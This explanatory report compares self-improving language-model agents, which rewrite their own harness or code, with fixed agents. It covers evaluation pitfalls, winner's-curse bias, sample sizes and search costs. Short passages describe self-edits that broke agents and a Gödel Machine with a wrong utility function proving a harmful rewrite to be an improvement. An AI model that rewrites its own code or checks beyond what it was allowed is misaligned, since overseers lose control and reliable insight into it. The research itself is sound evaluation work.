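# Self-improving agents compared with fixed agent frameworks: gains in task performance and new failure modes

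## How fixed and self-improving agents work

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This repeats until the model ends the run. People use agents to repair software, operate websites, search for information and run experiments. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (M, H). M is the model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. H is the harness, which is everything else in the agent: its prompts, tools, memory and control code. Other researchers call the harness a scaffold or a framework.

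The harness and weights of a fixed agent do not change in response to its results. Its developers may release new versions, but the agent itself carries nothing over from one task to the next. A self-improving agent changes its own harness or weights based on its results and keeps those changes for later tasks. The changes are meant to improve its performance. Experiments are needed to measure how much it gains over a fixed agent with the same model and budget, and to find what failures the changes cause.

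### One bug and a fixed agent

A useful harness can be very small. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents one written in about 60 lines of Python. Its only tool is the shell, the text interface for typing commands to a computer.

Take a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's username check accepts a name that ends in a line break. The check uses the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python the closing `$` matches the end of the text but also the spot just before a final line break. The bug is one of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the official fix. A run of the minimal agent might go like this:

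1. The program starts a list with two messages. The first, the system prompt, tells the model to wrap each command in a marked block and to run `exit` when it has finished. The second is the bug report.
2. The program sends the list to the model, which replies with a few words of reasoning and a command, say a search of the source code for "UsernameValidator".
3. A short function extracts the command from the reply. Python runs it in a fresh shell with a time limit of 30 seconds, and the program adds the output, here the path of a file, to the end of the list.
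4. The program sends the longer list back. The model prints the file, which shows two classes with the same faulty pattern, and then writes a command that replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.
5. The model runs a three-line script to confirm that the check now rejects "alice" plus a line break. Then it writes `exit` and the loop stops.

If a command hangs or the model's output is in the wrong format, a slightly more robust version adds the error message to the list and continues. mini-SWE-agent, the same team's research version, also uses the shell as its only tool and adds new messages only to the end of its history.

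After the agent finishes, the benchmark's grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. One set failed on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The other set passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

When the task ends, the program discards the message list. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this temporary state from the agent's lasting configuration of weights and harness. Suppose the model had to try four commands before it found the one that starts Django's own tests. On the next Django bug, it begins with the same system prompt and an empty history, and it may well try the same four again. A self-improving agent is meant to retain what it learned so that it doesn't have to repeat the search.

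### How much the harness can matter

An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, is a good recent example. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It tested GPT-6 Astra under two fixed harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, a technique known as compaction.

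The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap does not come from there, as a comparison at equal effort shows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
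| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

The better harness also cost less in every row. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) to about a sixth. OpenAI was testing its own product and has an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with it.

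People wrote both harnesses in this case, and neither changed. The comparison shows how much changing the harness can improve performance, and how much performance later edits could recover if the starting harness is poor.

### The evolution loop

Most of the systems that improve a harness automatically use some version of one procedure, harness evolution, which leaves the model's weights alone. It needs two roles. The executor is the model that does the tasks, and the proposer is the model that edits the harness. It also needs a search set, the tasks whose results guide the edits. In the formulation of Ding and colleagues the loop runs as follows:

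1. Run the tasks. The executor attempts every task in the search set with the current harness, and the program saves a trace of each attempt: the model's outputs, its commands, what came back, and the result.
2. Read the traces. The proposer looks through them for patterns of failure. Some systems let it browse the files of all earlier versions, and others paste selected records into its prompt.
3. Propose an edit. The proposer writes one or more candidate harnesses.
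4. Evaluate. The executor attempts the search set again with each candidate.
5. Keep or discard, according to the score.
6. Repeat, for a set number of rounds.

The score of a harness H on a set of tasks X is the average reward:

$$S_X(H) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} r(x, \tau_{H,x})$$

Here τ is the trace that the executor produces on task x with harness H, and r is the reward for that trace. For a bug fix, r is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

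For example, the minimal agent's traces from 100 bugs might show that in 30 of them the executor wrote `exit` without running the project's tests. The proposer might then add a reminder to the system prompt, or a few lines of control code that answer the first `exit` with a reminder. If the agent then solves 46 bugs, up from 41, the loop keeps the change.

In the formulation above, the loop finally picks the version that scored highest on the search set, and the original harness is among the candidates. The winner's recorded score therefore cannot be lower than the starting score, even if every edit was worthless. An agent's score also varies from run to run, so the best of twenty versions will tend to look better than it is. For these reasons, careful studies add a held-out set of tasks that are not used to propose or choose edits. Some systems also check candidates on a third group of tasks,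 a validation set, before accepting an edit. These tasks do not count as held-out because they help decide which edits are kept.

Ren and colleagues trace the idea of self-improving programs back through Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel Machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. Current systems use a test score instead of a proof, which makes them practical but only as trustworthy as the test.

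### What changes, and when

An agent can improve through updates to its model's weights or edits to its harness. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow and expensive but stable, with gains that spread across many kinds of task. They describe harness edits as quick, easier to undo and more closely tied to their context. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. One that updates weights is the Self-Challenging Agent, in which a model writes programming problems with executable checks, tries to solve them, and is then trained on the solutions that worked.

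The smallest change an agent can make to its harness is to its memory. ExpeL turns past attempts into written rules for later ones; for the Django agent, such a rule might be the command that starts the tests. Changing its tools goes further, because the agent saves working code, such as a script that runs only the tests affected by a change. An agent can also change its workflow, meaning the order and division of the work, so that one call to the model reproduces the bug, another writes the repair and a third reviews it. The broadest change is to the agent's own source code, which contains all of these. The Self-Improving Coding Agent edits the code it runs on, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also a coding agent, produces modified versions of itself. Such an edit can improve any part of the harness, including the code for making further edits, but it can also break that code.

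When an agent improves itself matters as much as what it changes. In many studies, all the improvement happens before deployment. The system searches for a better harness, and the researchers freeze the best one, so the deployed agent is fixed. Comparing a "self-improving" agent with a "fixed" one then means comparing two frozen harnesses, one produced by a search and one written by people.

Other agents change between tasks, while they are in use. Gao and colleagues describe this as a sequence in which the agent after task j depends on the agent before it, its trace on that task and the feedback it received. Performance is then the total over all the tasks, so a bad lesson from an early task lowers that total through every later task it affects.

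Changes that an agent makes during a task are hard to classify. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, the model built a set of tools for each game. In one maze game it wrote a navigation program, then one with rules for combat, then one that modelled moving patrols. By the definition above, this counts as self-improvement only if the agent keeps the tools for later games; otherwise it is a fixed agent doing a long task well. Gao and colleagues also require a lasting effect on behaviour, but they have a category for borderline methods, "proto-evolution".

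### Who does the editing

In some systems the same model is both proposer and executor, so the agent edits itself. In others a separate designer, often a much stronger model, edits an agent that never sees its own code. Researchers call both harness evolution, and Ding and colleagues test both. They run the AHE framework with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles, and two others, Meta-Harness and SkillOpt, with Opus 4.8 as the designer. The smallest executor that Opus 4.8 designs for has 0.8 billion weights.

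A strong, separate designer can write its own knowledge of the task into a weak executor's harness. The resulting agent may work well, but the improvement then comes at least as much from the designer's ability as from the agent's experience. A separate designer also stays the same from round to round unless someone improves it too. An agent that edits itself can in principle get better at editing, so that later rounds gain more than earlier ones. People usually mean this compounding when they speak of recursive self-improvement, but self-editing doesn't guarantee it.

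### Counting successes

Models give different outputs on different runs, so a score needs a rule about attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a given task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 92%. A real pass@5 can be far lower. An agent that always solves the same 40 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest also has a pass@1 of 40%, but more attempts add nothing. Pass@k also assumes something can recognise the successful attempt. Hidden tests do that in a benchmark, but a programmer with five different repairs for one bug still has to choose between them.

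Repeated attempts are one form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each task, by repetition or revision, without changing the harness. For questions with short answers, a program can take a majority vote over many attempts. Test-time scaling involves no learning, and anyone can apply it to a fixed agent. A self-improving agent may also add it to its own harness. For example, a proposer may discover that drafting five repairs and picking the best raises the score, and write that procedure into the harness. The score then rises because of extra computation that a fixed agent could also have used.

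### Four benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Software engineers selected the tasks in 2024 after checking 1,699 candidates for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The SWE-bench team also keeps a leaderboard where every model runs in the same shell-only harness, so that only the models differ. Studies of harness evolution instead keep the model fixed and change the harness.

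In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its first reason was that many of the tests were bad. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions. For example, one fails any repair that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, though nothing in the task tells the agent to use that name. OpenAI examined only hard tasks, so the percentage is a poor guide to the rest, but 82 tasks is already about a sixth of the benchmark.

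The second reason was leakage. The tasks come from public code, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce official fixes or task descriptions for at least some of them. For the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the official fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier. When two harnesses use the same model, leakage should raise both scores, so it distorts the difference between them less than it distorts a measure of the model's ability. The higher scores do, however, leave less room for a better harness to improve the result. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later noted that the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

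Polyglot, from the makers of the coding assistant Aider, has 225 programming exercises in six languages. They are short, self-contained problems from the teaching site Exercism. Each takes little compute to run, which matters because an evolution loop must run them many times. The exercises and many solutions to them are public, so it is reasonable to suspect leakage into training data here too.

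Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as building a program or configuring a server, by checking the state of the machine after the agent finishes. Ding and colleagues cite it and SWE-bench as benchmarks where changing only the harness has moved scores by a wide margin.

Unlike the other three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 requires the agent to work out what the goal is. Its score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both harnesses and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which still leaves room for improvement.

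## What a fair comparison must control

To measure how much self-improvement adds, take one model and build two agents on it: a fixed agent, and the agent that a self-improvement process produced. Give both of them tasks that played no part in the improvement, and let both sides spend the same total amount. What matters is the difference in their success rates:

$$\Delta = S_X(H_{\text{evolved}}) - S_X(H_{\text{fixed}})$$

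X is the set of unseen tasks and S is the average reward, as before. If self-improvement changes the weights instead of the harness, both sides start from the same weights. The costs are equal when

$$C_{\text{search}} + n\,c_{\text{evolved}} = n\,c_{\text{fixed}}$$

The first term is the one-off cost of the search, n is the number of tasks the agent will then do, and c is the cost per task. The fixed agent does no search, so it can spend more on each task, for example on repeated attempts.

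### The same model, information and effort

A change of model can outweigh the effect of self-improvement. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, two methods that write lessons into the agent's memory after each task, on benchmarks including WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites. In the original ReasoningBank study, the memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 684 of these tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3% with GPT-5-mini, a newer harness and no memory. Comparing 53.9% with 55.3% would make the memory look useless, even though it had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 7.2 points.

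A fair comparison must also control for which model proposes the edits. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 14 to 24 points on TREC, a question-sorting task, when it rewrote its own instructions. It gained 26 to 33 points when a model with 14 billion parameters rewrote them. A fair fixed baseline for the second agent would also use an instruction written by the larger model.

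People can give a system information about the problem through its prompts. ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, comes with expert hints for packing circles into a square. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran it three times with the hints and three times with a minimal prompt. It matched its published result in all three runs with the hints but in only one without them. A rival system tested without the hints would look less efficient than it is.

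If the evolution loop gets the benchmark's test results for its attempts during the search, the fixed agent should get the same feedback on its own attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, test two conditions. In the first, no method receives test results, and a fixed agent that makes several attempts has to pick one by its own judgment. In the second, every method receives them, and the fixed agent can submit any attempt that passes.

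They also match effort by allowing five attempts per task. The fixed agent makes all five with the same harness, while the evolution loop runs each task once in each of five rounds. The match leaves out the tokens the proposer uses to read traces and write edits. Without a match like this, a comparison of best scores is "partly measuring who searched harder" (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the ranking of search methods changes with the budget, so even a matched comparison holds only for the budget it used.

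### A strong starting agent

A loop that starts from a poor agent can gain a lot by adding things that any competent developer would have included. In Hu and Tang's experiments with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the model started from a one-sentence instruction and improved its accuracy on unseen TREC questions by 37 to 39 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first rewrite. When they restarted the loop from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced, accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points with 16 questions to guide the search and rose by 4.3 points with 256.

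Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in web agents. When added to their stronger baseline, ReasoningBank raised the WebArena score by 1.5 points, a gain that was indistinguishable from chance over three runs, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered the score by 0.7 points. In an earlier study with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agent Workflow Memory had raised the score from 32.7% to 36.3%.

A fair comparison needs two fixed agents. Comparing the improved agent with its original version shows whether the loop had any effect, and comparing it with the best available hand-built agent shows whether it is worth using. Wang and colleagues start from a minimal harness with a single shell tool in their Terminal-Bench experiments, as earlier studies had done. In their later experiments on games, they start from well-engineered harnesses because, they argue, a search from a minimal harness may only rediscover standard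 practice.

### Why the best score is too high

It is easy to work out how much the best of many noisy scores flatters the winner. Suppose a search produces 80 candidate harnesses and none of the edits does anything: every candidate truly solves 50% of tasks. The program scores each one on 60 tasks. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065$$

or about 6.5 points, roughly four tasks. About two-thirds of the candidates will score between 43.5% and 56.5%. But the largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate will therefore look like 50 + 2.43 × 6.5, or about 66%. On fresh tasks it goes back to 50%. The log of the search shows a gain of 16 points, and none of it is real.

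Hu and Tang give a formula that also covers candidates that really do differ. For K candidates scored on a fresh set of tasks, the winner's score overstates its true gain by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. In the example, h² is zero. If the candidates' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, h² would be one half and σ about 9.1 points. The winner of 80 candidates would then score about 22 points above the average candidate. About 11 of those points would be real, so the search would have been worth running even though the measured gain was twice the real one.

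The example is pessimistic because it assumes independent errors. Candidates usually attempt the same tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores together without creating a lucky winner. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) tested this in AutoML, the automatic choice of machine-learning models. With 80 candidates, selecting on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, about a fifth of the 1.30-point bound based on independent errors. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight configurations of a language model. The best score was 3.1 points too high when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when the 64 questions were split among them, 8 each, though part of that gap is due to the smaller sets.

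Agents probably fall somewhere in between. Unlike a trained classifier, which gives the same answer every time, an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and this random variation is not shared between candidates.

Hu and Tang's loops are the closest real case to the worked example, because a full run also produces 80 candidates, with four rewrites in each of 20 rounds. With 64 questions in the search set, the final instruction's score was inflated by about 7 points, a little under half of what the example predicts. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the search set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The questions were short and required no tools. Hu and Tang expect a larger effect for agents, to the extent that the extra randomness in agent runs differs from one candidate to the next.

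Gideoni and colleagues saw something similar with programs that chain several model calls to solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Automatic searches chose designs by their scores on the 2024 problems, and the researchers then tested those designs on the 2025 problems. The accuracy of a hand-written majority vote fell by about 5% between the two years, probably because the 2025 problems are harder. The accuracy of the designs from every automatic search fell by more than 10%. When the researchers scored the chosen designs ten more times on the 2024 problems, accuracy was lower than the searches had recorded, so luck in the selection explains at least part of the extra drop.

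Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting edits, including one that required each winner to beat the current version again on a second half of the search set. Over whole runs, none beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scores best. However, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the estimated gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This added about a tenth to the resources used by the smallest loops.

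### How many tasks, and how many searches

An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain in those experiments. Testing on fresh tasks removes selection bias but not sampling error, which takes a surprisingly large number of tasks to make negligible.

Suppose the evolved agent really is 5 points better, with both agents near 50%. A common standard asks for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. That means a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If each agent gets its own sample of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is

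$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

It is much cheaper to give both agents the same tasks. A task that both solve, or both fail, says nothing about which agent is better, so only the disagreements count. If the agents disagree on a fraction q of the tasks and the true difference is d, the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(q - d^2)}{d^2}$$

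If the agents disagree on 20% of tasks, the comparison needs about 620 tasks. They would disagree on about 124 of these, with the evolved agent winning about 78 and losing about 46. If they disagreed less often, fewer tasks would be enough.

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks. If two agents get different results on 20% of them, a comparison with one run per agent can detect a difference of about 13 points or more with 80% power, and a true gain of 5 points would reach significance less than one time in five. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) points out that when all m disagreements favour the same agent, the exact paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m, which first drops below 0.05 at six disagreements. On 89 tasks, the observed gap must therefore be at least 6.7 points to be significant, even if the better agent passes every task the other passes.

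Studies that calculated the smallest difference they could detect got figures in the same range. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark with 84 tasks, can detect a difference of 9.2 points between the median pair of models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses and needed 447 tasks to detect a difference of 5.2 points. At the rate its runs disagreed, a comparison with fewer than 55 tasks could not have had 80% power to detect any difference.

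Holding out tasks from a small benchmark leaves few for the final test. To test evolved harnesses on unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. By the formula above, a single run on 34 tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points or more. They averaged two runs and tested three models, which helps, but finding no difference on 34 tasks still can't rule out a gain of a few points.

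Repeated runs are a partial remedy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with typical variation between runs, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference in pass@1. Such a difference shows that one agent is better on the tasks tested, but showing that the advantage carries over to other tasks requires testing on more of them.

A fair comparison must also repeat the search, because each search can end with a different agent. Ye and colleagues ran each of their memory methods three times under identical conditions. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than without it. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An early success or failure changes what goes into memory, which affects every later task.

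Task order affected the results more than random variation did. WebArena's default order begins with easier tasks. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in that order but lost 4.5 in shuffled orders. A single run in the default order would not have shown this effect.

### When a search pays for itself

The cost condition depends on n, the number of tasks the agent will do after the search. Take a search that costs $22,000, the published estimate for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Suppose the alternative is to keep the original agent and let it make repeated attempts, at an extra $2 per task. The $2 is purely illustrative. The search breaks even at

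$$n = \frac{C_{\text{search}}}{c_{\text{fixed}} - c_{\text{evolved}}} = \frac{22{,}000}{2} = 11{,}000 \text{ tasks}$$

This assumes that the evolved agent performs as well as the repeated attempts and costs no more per run than the original. Both assumptions are generous. If the evolved agent cost 50 cents more per run, it would break even only after about 14,700 tasks, and if it cost $2 more, it would never break even. An evolved agent that solves fewer tasks than the repeated attempts may not be worth using even if it is cheaper.

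Benchmark comparisons easily favour the evolved agent when they leave out the cost of the search. Spread over the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the $22,000 search cost is about $247 per task. If a comparison covers only those tasks, it should let the fixed agent spend an extra $247 on each. A company with a million similar tasks a year could reasonably ignore the search cost and compare only the cost per run.

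El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, measured break-even points for a model that designs agents as short programs. They calculated the cost per correct answer on four sets of questions, including the cost of the search for a design. The designed agents cost more per question than the hand-written ones they started from. Their higher accuracy made up for this after about 15,000 questions on DROP (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge), but never did on the other two sets, which test mathematics and graduate-level science.

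### The evidence a claim of improvement needs

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement and recorded what each one tested. Their requirements, together with the calculations above, suggest what to look for in a study that claims an evolved agent is better:

- Repeated searches. The researchers run the whole search several times from the same start and report every result, including the failures. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more full runs. Scoring one evolved agent several times does not count.
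- Held-out tasks. 60% of the studies tested on tasks that had played no part in any selection. The grader matters too: if a language model judged the candidates during the search and the same model judges the final test, its mistakes carry over even when the tasks are new.
- A matched budget. The fixed agent gets the same model and feedback and the same total spending, which includes the proposer's calls and all the candidates that the search threw away.
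- Counts of tasks gained and lost. A net gain of five tasks could mean five gained and none lost, or 30 gained and 25 lost. The second agent has broken 25 things that used to work, and its net gain is weaker evidence of any improvement.
- Retests on earlier tasks. After later rounds of editing, the agent attempts the tasks that earlier versions solved. A claim that gains build up over time needs a score for every kept version on one fixed set of tasks, because a test of the final version alone can't show it.

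To show that an agent has become better at improving itself, researchers need one more experiment, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers apply the editing procedures from early and late in the run separately to the same starting agent, with the same budget, and compare the resulting agents. Four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison.

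## Before-and-after results from agents that rewrite their own code

In the best-known experiments on self-improving agents, researchers score a coding agent on a benchmark, let it edit its own source code over several rounds, and report the best version's score. The gains are often large, but the largest came from agents that started out weak, and hardly any of these experiments gave a fixed agent the same resources for comparison.

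### From a proof to a test score

Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, and it searches for such proofs while it works on its tasks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, note that the theory covers a machine with only one life, which can't try a rewrite and then start again. The theory also accounts for the time the machine spends on proofs instead of earning reward.

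Nobody knows how to write such a proof for an agent that runs on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which sounds useful but may not help, depending on the model's training and the tasks. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Current systems therefore use benchmark scores instead.

A benchmark score is a much weaker check than a Gödel Machine's proof, which covers everything the machine can expect to happen after a rewrite, including the later rewrites it makes possible. The score covers only one version's results on perhaps 60 tasks, and luck affects those results. Suppose an edit raises an agent's score from 41 to 46 tasks in 100 but makes the agent worse at editing code as large as its own. A benchmark loop would accept the edit and let the worse editor write the next version, even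 if the later harm outweighed the gain. A Gödel Machine would reject the edit in that case.

Both share a weakness because the proof concerns the utility function that people gave the machine. If that function is wrong, the machine will correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement under it.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its entire Python codebase. After every round the agent attempts a set of benchmarks, and the program stores the new version and its results in an archive. The best version so far then reads through the archive, picks one improvement and writes it into the code. "Best" includes speed and cost as well as success:

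$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here p is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, c is the cost of a problem in dollars, and t is the time in seconds. The program stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility. Saving 15 seconds per problem raises utility as much as gaining 2.5 percentage points on the benchmark.

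The run lasted 15 rounds, cost about $7,000 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53%, though not steadily. The first edit lowered it to 14%. It reached 38% with the fourth version, fell from 44% to 27% with the thirteenth, and reached 53% with the fourteenth. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of these swings are probably noise. The overall rise of 36 points is too large to be noise, because if all 16 versions were equally good, the highest score would be only about 12 points above their average.

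It is less clear how much of the gain would remain with a better starting agent. The first version could change a file only by rewriting all of it, which is slow, and it had five minutes per task. Robeyns and colleagues say that the time limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. One of the first tools the agent added changes only selected lines of a file. At the ninth version, it wrote a tool for finding where a program defines a given name, and its score on a test of that skill rose from 33% to 40%.

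The loop improved scores little on tasks where the model needed less help from its harness. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, rose from 65% to 71%. In a separate run on AIME mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average score stayed close to its initial 76%. In many cases the main agent just passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. At high effort, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's additions, meant to induce careful reasoning, interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning and made it worse.

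They also had trouble getting good ideas from the agent. Early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a run that began with a poor suggestion, such as caching open files, often produced variations of it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Self-Improving Coding Agent always builds on its best version. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid getting stuck that way, because an edit that lowers the score now may be a step towards a better agent later. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore keeps every working version in its archive and can return to any of them. It starts from a single agent with two tools, a shell and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. One iteration runs as follows:

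1. Choose a parent from the archive, by the formula below.
2. Diagnose a failure. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement in the form of a bug report.
3. Edit. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treats its own code as the project to repair and carries out the proposal. This produces a new agent.
4. Test in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, ten tasks check that the new agent can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and is among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
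5. Store the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The parent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. Even an agent at 20% with no children gets 0.05, about half the weight of the first.

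The main experiments ran for 80 iterations. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. Self-edits broke the other 39 so badly that the system discarded them. A developer who let an agent edit itself without checking for this could end up with no working agent.

The diagnosis step also uses information that a fixed agent never has. The o1 model receives the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task and their results. It is prompted for improvements that would help on any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the edits. Still, in a fair comparison, the fixed agent's developer could learn from the same tests.

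### Where the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain came from

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, with o3-mini attempting the tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225. If the final agent again solved 38% of the first 50, it solved only about 29% of the other 175. The gain on those 175 would then be about 14 points, compared with 24 on the first 50, a drop consistent with selection bias.

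The agent changed its editor to show a range of lines and to replace text without rewriting the whole file. It also added a check for repairs that are empty or touch only test files, and allowed up to three attempts. Later versions used test-time scaling. They wrote several repairs, gave each new attempt a record of the earlier ones, and had a model choose the best. Line-based editing also appeared in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, and human developers had been using it for years.

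Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most important for judging self-improvement, because its editor never improves and gains cannot compound. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain came from an ordinary search with a fixed editor. The remaining 11 points suggest that improved agents also make better edits, but this evidence is weak because Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

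The budgets also differed. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the versions in the second and last rows cost about $10,000 each. Much of this difference probably comes from testing, because scoring an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350. Each cheaper run produced only 26 working agents in 80 iterations (32.5%), which would cost about $9,000 to test, compared with $14,000 for the full system's 41. Producing more working agents is a real advantage of the full system, but it also means more chances to get a high score. With another $12,000, the fixed editor could have produced many more agents and had more of those chances too.

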